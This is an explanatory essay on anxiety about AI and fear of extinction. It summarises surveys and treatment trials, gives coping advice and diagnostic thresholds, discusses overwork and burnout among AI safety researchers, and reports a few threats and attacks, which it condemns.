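In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jenny and Justin Matthews, therapists who treat anxiety, say more of their clients are now anxious about AI. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Justin Matthews attributes much of their clients' anxiety to uncertainty about jobs. He describes it as anticipatory anxiety, or worry about something that hasn't happened yet, and says it can take over until people are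 no longer really present with friends and family.

Researchers have often measured anxiety about AI, but seldom the fear that it will kill everyone. Many studies use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire of 21 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes its four parts, which cover learning to use AI, job losses, society's dependence on AI and fear of humanlike machines. None of them concerns extinction. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports the answers of 3,270 German adults in January 2025. Their average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the midpoint of 84. Women, older people and those with less education scored highest.

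*Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* combines studies of hospital and clinic staff that used the same scale. The results are useful to an employer who is introducing AI, but not to someone who fears catastrophe. A safety researcher who expects extinction but enjoys using AI could score far below a retired man who dreads having to learn a chatbot.

In an earlier study, Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people in Saudi Arabia about existential fears, and 96% reported a fear of death connected with AI. That is far above the share of Americans who think AI is even somewhat likely to destroy humanity, so the questions probably led people to report this fear. Nobody yet knows how many people are so distressed about AI that it interferes with their lives, or whether that number rose in September 2026.

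### What helps, and how good the evidence is

No published trial seems to have tested a treatment for fear of extinction from AI. The closest evidence comes from trials in people who were anxious about climate change or their health, and from research on sleep, exercise and social media.

How much AI news a person reads is the easiest thing to change. Jenny Matthews advises people to watch how much they take in. Her husband suggests checking the motive first, and says that reading to understand AI is fine but reading out of a compulsive worry gives in to the fear. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Deactivating improved their well-being by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and left them knowing less about the news.

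Most people lose little by following less AI news. An hour a day adds up to about nine working weeks a year, and very little of the news would change anyone's savings rate or career. A person who has already written down which developments would change their plans can read one good summary a week and check it against that list. People whose jobs involve AI can't avoid the news, but they can stop reading it in bed. One reader of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, slept badly until a girlfriend suggested that the bedtime reading might be to blame. The reader stopped reading it at bedtime and slept well again.

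Sleep is worth protecting because better sleep seems to reduce anxiety. Freeman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,755 British university students with insomnia to online treatment or usual care. The treated students slept better and reported less anxiety and depression. Noetel and colleagues (2024) combined 218 exercise trials with about 14,000 participants who had depression, and found that walking or jogging, yoga and strength training all gave moderate relief. Many of the trials were of low quality, partly because participants knew whether they were exercising. Still, a regular bedtime and a daily walk have mostly good side effects.

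Jenny Matthews recommends an exercise called 5-4-3-2-1 for moments of panic. The person names five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. This is meant to move their attention from imagined scenes to the room. Hardly any controlled research has tested the exercise by itself, but it takes about two minutes and is free. It doesn't address whether AI is dangerous, so the worry may soon return. Anyone who has chest pain or trouble breathing for the first time should see a doctor promptly rather than assume the cause is anxiety.

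Acting on the risk with other people may help more than worrying alone. Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and young adults about climate anxiety, depression and what they did for the environment. Climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. Individual actions such as recycling showed no such pattern. The survey was taken only once, so less depressed people may just find it easier to take part in collective action.

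Fiske's review found that activists were more hopeful than other people in some studies, but they often worried more too, and thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day. They differed from other people mainly in believing that citizens could prevent a war and in having the support of friends and family. A group that campaigns for a particular law and goes out to eat afterwards offers both. Some online groups mostly exchange estimates of when everyone will die, and a member who feels worse after each visit has good reason to leave.

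Therapy has stronger evidence behind it, though therapists have to adapt it. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) usually starts by asking a client to write down a frightening prediction and test it, so somebody who fears a heart attack on the stairs climbs the stairs. A therapist can't test whether AI will kill everyone, but many smaller predictions keep the anxiety going, and clients can test those. A client may believe that they will miss a warning they needed if they stop checking the news, or that they couldn't enjoy a wedding while thinking about AI. They can check both within a fortnight. The therapist also helps the client gradually reduce habits that bring brief relief and then more worry, such as asking friends for reassurance or rereading optimistic forecasts.

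In acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), the client practises noticing a thought such as "my children won't grow up" as a thought, without arguing with it or obeying it. They then work out what they care about and take small steps towards it while still afraid. The approach suits fears about AI because client and therapist don't need to agree on how likely the feared outcome is.

The trial most relevant to anxiety about AI is small. Lindhé and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 people in Sweden who were distressed about climate change to eight weeks of online CBT or a waiting list. The CBT group improved more on measures of depression and stress. In a much larger trial by Tyrer and colleagues (2014), 444 English hospital patients with severe health anxiety received either a short course of CBT or ordinary care. After a year, 14% of the CBT group had normal levels of health anxiety,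 compared with 7% of those given ordinary care. CBT helped, but most of the patients who received it still had raised health anxiety. Most patients in the trial were afraid of illnesses they didn't have.

Cancer survivors are a better comparison, because cancer sometimes returns and no therapist can promise that it won't. Butow and colleagues (2017) studied 222 survivors with a strong fear of recurrence. Some had five sessions of a therapy that drew partly on ACT, and the rest learned relaxation techniques. Fear fell more in the therapy group, and the difference remained six months later. Unlike cancer survivors, people who fear AI have no doctor who can tell them the odds, but the therapy didn't depend on lowering the risk.

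Clients can use the first session to ask how the therapist would approach a fear that some experts share. A therapist who insists that the fear is absurd will spend the sessions arguing, and one who becomes frightened too won't help either. The most useful reply is probably that the therapist can't judge the risk but can help the client spend less of the day worrying about it.

### When worry has become an illness

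Believing that AI may cause a catastrophe isn't a mental illness, however likely the person thinks it is. Doctors look at how the person's life is affected. They usually diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone has worried excessively about several things on most days for at least six months and can't control the worry. The person must also have several symptoms such as poor sleep, muscle tension, irritability or trouble concentrating, and the worry must cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life. Doctors can diagnose depression sooner, after two weeks of low mood or loss of interest along with other symptoms.

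Someone who has stopped going to work, eating properly or answering friends should see a doctor now rather than wait six months to meet a diagnostic definition. Medication and therapy can both help, and neither requires the patient to give up their forecast about AI. Any earlier anxiety or depression is also worth mentioning to the doctor. In Fiske's review, people who were very anxious about nuclear war tended to have lower self-esteem and to feel less supported, though it wasn't clear which came first.

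Anyone who is thinking about suicide needs professional help immediately. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In Britain and Ireland, they can call the Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services. A worried friend should ask directly about suicide, since research has found no sign that asking puts the idea into someone's head, and should stay with the person until help arrives. Depression makes hopelessness feel like an accurate conclusion about the world, so it is a bad time to trust any forecast. Hopelessness often lifts with treatment, and the PhD student's despair lifted when his circumstances changed.

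### Overwork in AI safety jobs

Some people respond to the fear by working constantly. Their reasoning seems sound at each step. If the next few years decide whether humanity survives, an evening of research is worth more than an evening at the cinema, and the same is true of the next evening. But the argument has no stopping point. Henry, the safety researcher, applied the same reasoning to relationships and gave up dating.

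*Escaping the anxiety trap*, an essay by an effective altruist, attributes anxiety to having impossible goals while believing that it is unacceptable to miss them. Preventing extinction is an impossible goal for one person, so someone who can't accept falling short will feel guilty however many hours they work. The writer's main advice is to experiment, because nobody can work out what will help just by thinking about it. Golf eventually stopped helping the writer, but salsa dancing worked, which nobody who knew them would have predicted.

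As a young donor, Julia Wise cried over a candied apple because the money could have gone to someone much poorer. She later began setting a yearly donation budget, which let her spend the rest of her money without guilt. A limit on working hours does the same for time off. A researcher who has decided to work 45 hours a week doesn't have to justify each dinner with a friend when they could be working to reduce AI risk.

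The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic stress at work, with exhaustion, growing cynicism about the job and a sense of getting less done. In AI safety the cynicism may look like realism, since some informed people also believe that "nothing we do matters". A change in someone's opinion is a better sign of burnout than the opinion itself. A researcher who was hopeful in March and contemptuous of every project in June, though the evidence has hardly changed, is probably exhausted. Friends may notice earlier signs, such as a third cancelled visit or a day off spent checking the office chat.

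The argument for overwork is strongest when the deadline is close, as when soldiers or surgeons work through the night. But even in wartime, very long hours can add little output. Pencavel (2015) analysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that output rose roughly in line with hours up to about 49 a week, and then more and more slowly. Workers who put in 70 hours produced little more than those who put in 56. Tired researchers may do even worse, because research needs more judgement than filling shells, though they can also choose which tasks to do when tired.

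Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steady researcher produces one unit of useful work a year. A researcher who works very long hours produces 1.2, but has a 25% chance of burning out by the end of each year worked. The table shows their expected output by the time AGI arrives. In the third column, a researcher who burns out takes a year off, and in the fourth, they leave the field for good.

| AGI arrives in | Steady hours | Long hours, burnout costs a year | Long hours, burnout ends the career |
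|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 9.8 | 4.5 |

Long hours are clearly better only if AGI arrives within about a year. If it arrives later, they add little output or reduce it a lot. With the career example's probabilities for AGI in four, ten or twenty-five years, the steady researcher produces 11.4 units on average. The overworked researcher produces 11.1 if they lose a year to each burnout, and 4.1 if the first burnout ends their career. Someone who never burns out would do better with long hours, but people are poor at predicting whether they will burn out.

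A short burst of long hours can still make sense. If a legislature votes on an AI bill in three weeks, the people who drafted it may reasonably work every evening until the vote and then take a week off. Long hours become a problem when people treat every month as crucial. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which doesn't ask people to relax now, guesses that by 2028 timelines will look a little longer than people once thought. If so, a person who gave up sleep and friends to meet a deadline in 2027 would be asked to keep up the same pace to meet one in 2030.

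Managers can do more about overwork than individuals can. A junior researcher who sees the director sending messages at midnight will conclude that the organisation expects long hours, whatever its leave policy. Directors who take their holidays and turn down work that staff have no time for show everyone else that they can do the same. Because supervisors are scarce, one senior person's burnout can stop the work of several juniors.

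### Threats and violence

In a very few cases, fear of AI has led to threats or violence. According to Wired, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat from a man who had been active in the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man over an attack on Sam Altman's home, in which nobody was hurt. PauseAI condemned the attack. Such violence is wrong whatever the risk from AI, and it would also discredit the peaceful campaigns that most worried people support. Anyone who hears a friend talk about hurting people who work on AI should tell the police, as Stop AI did.
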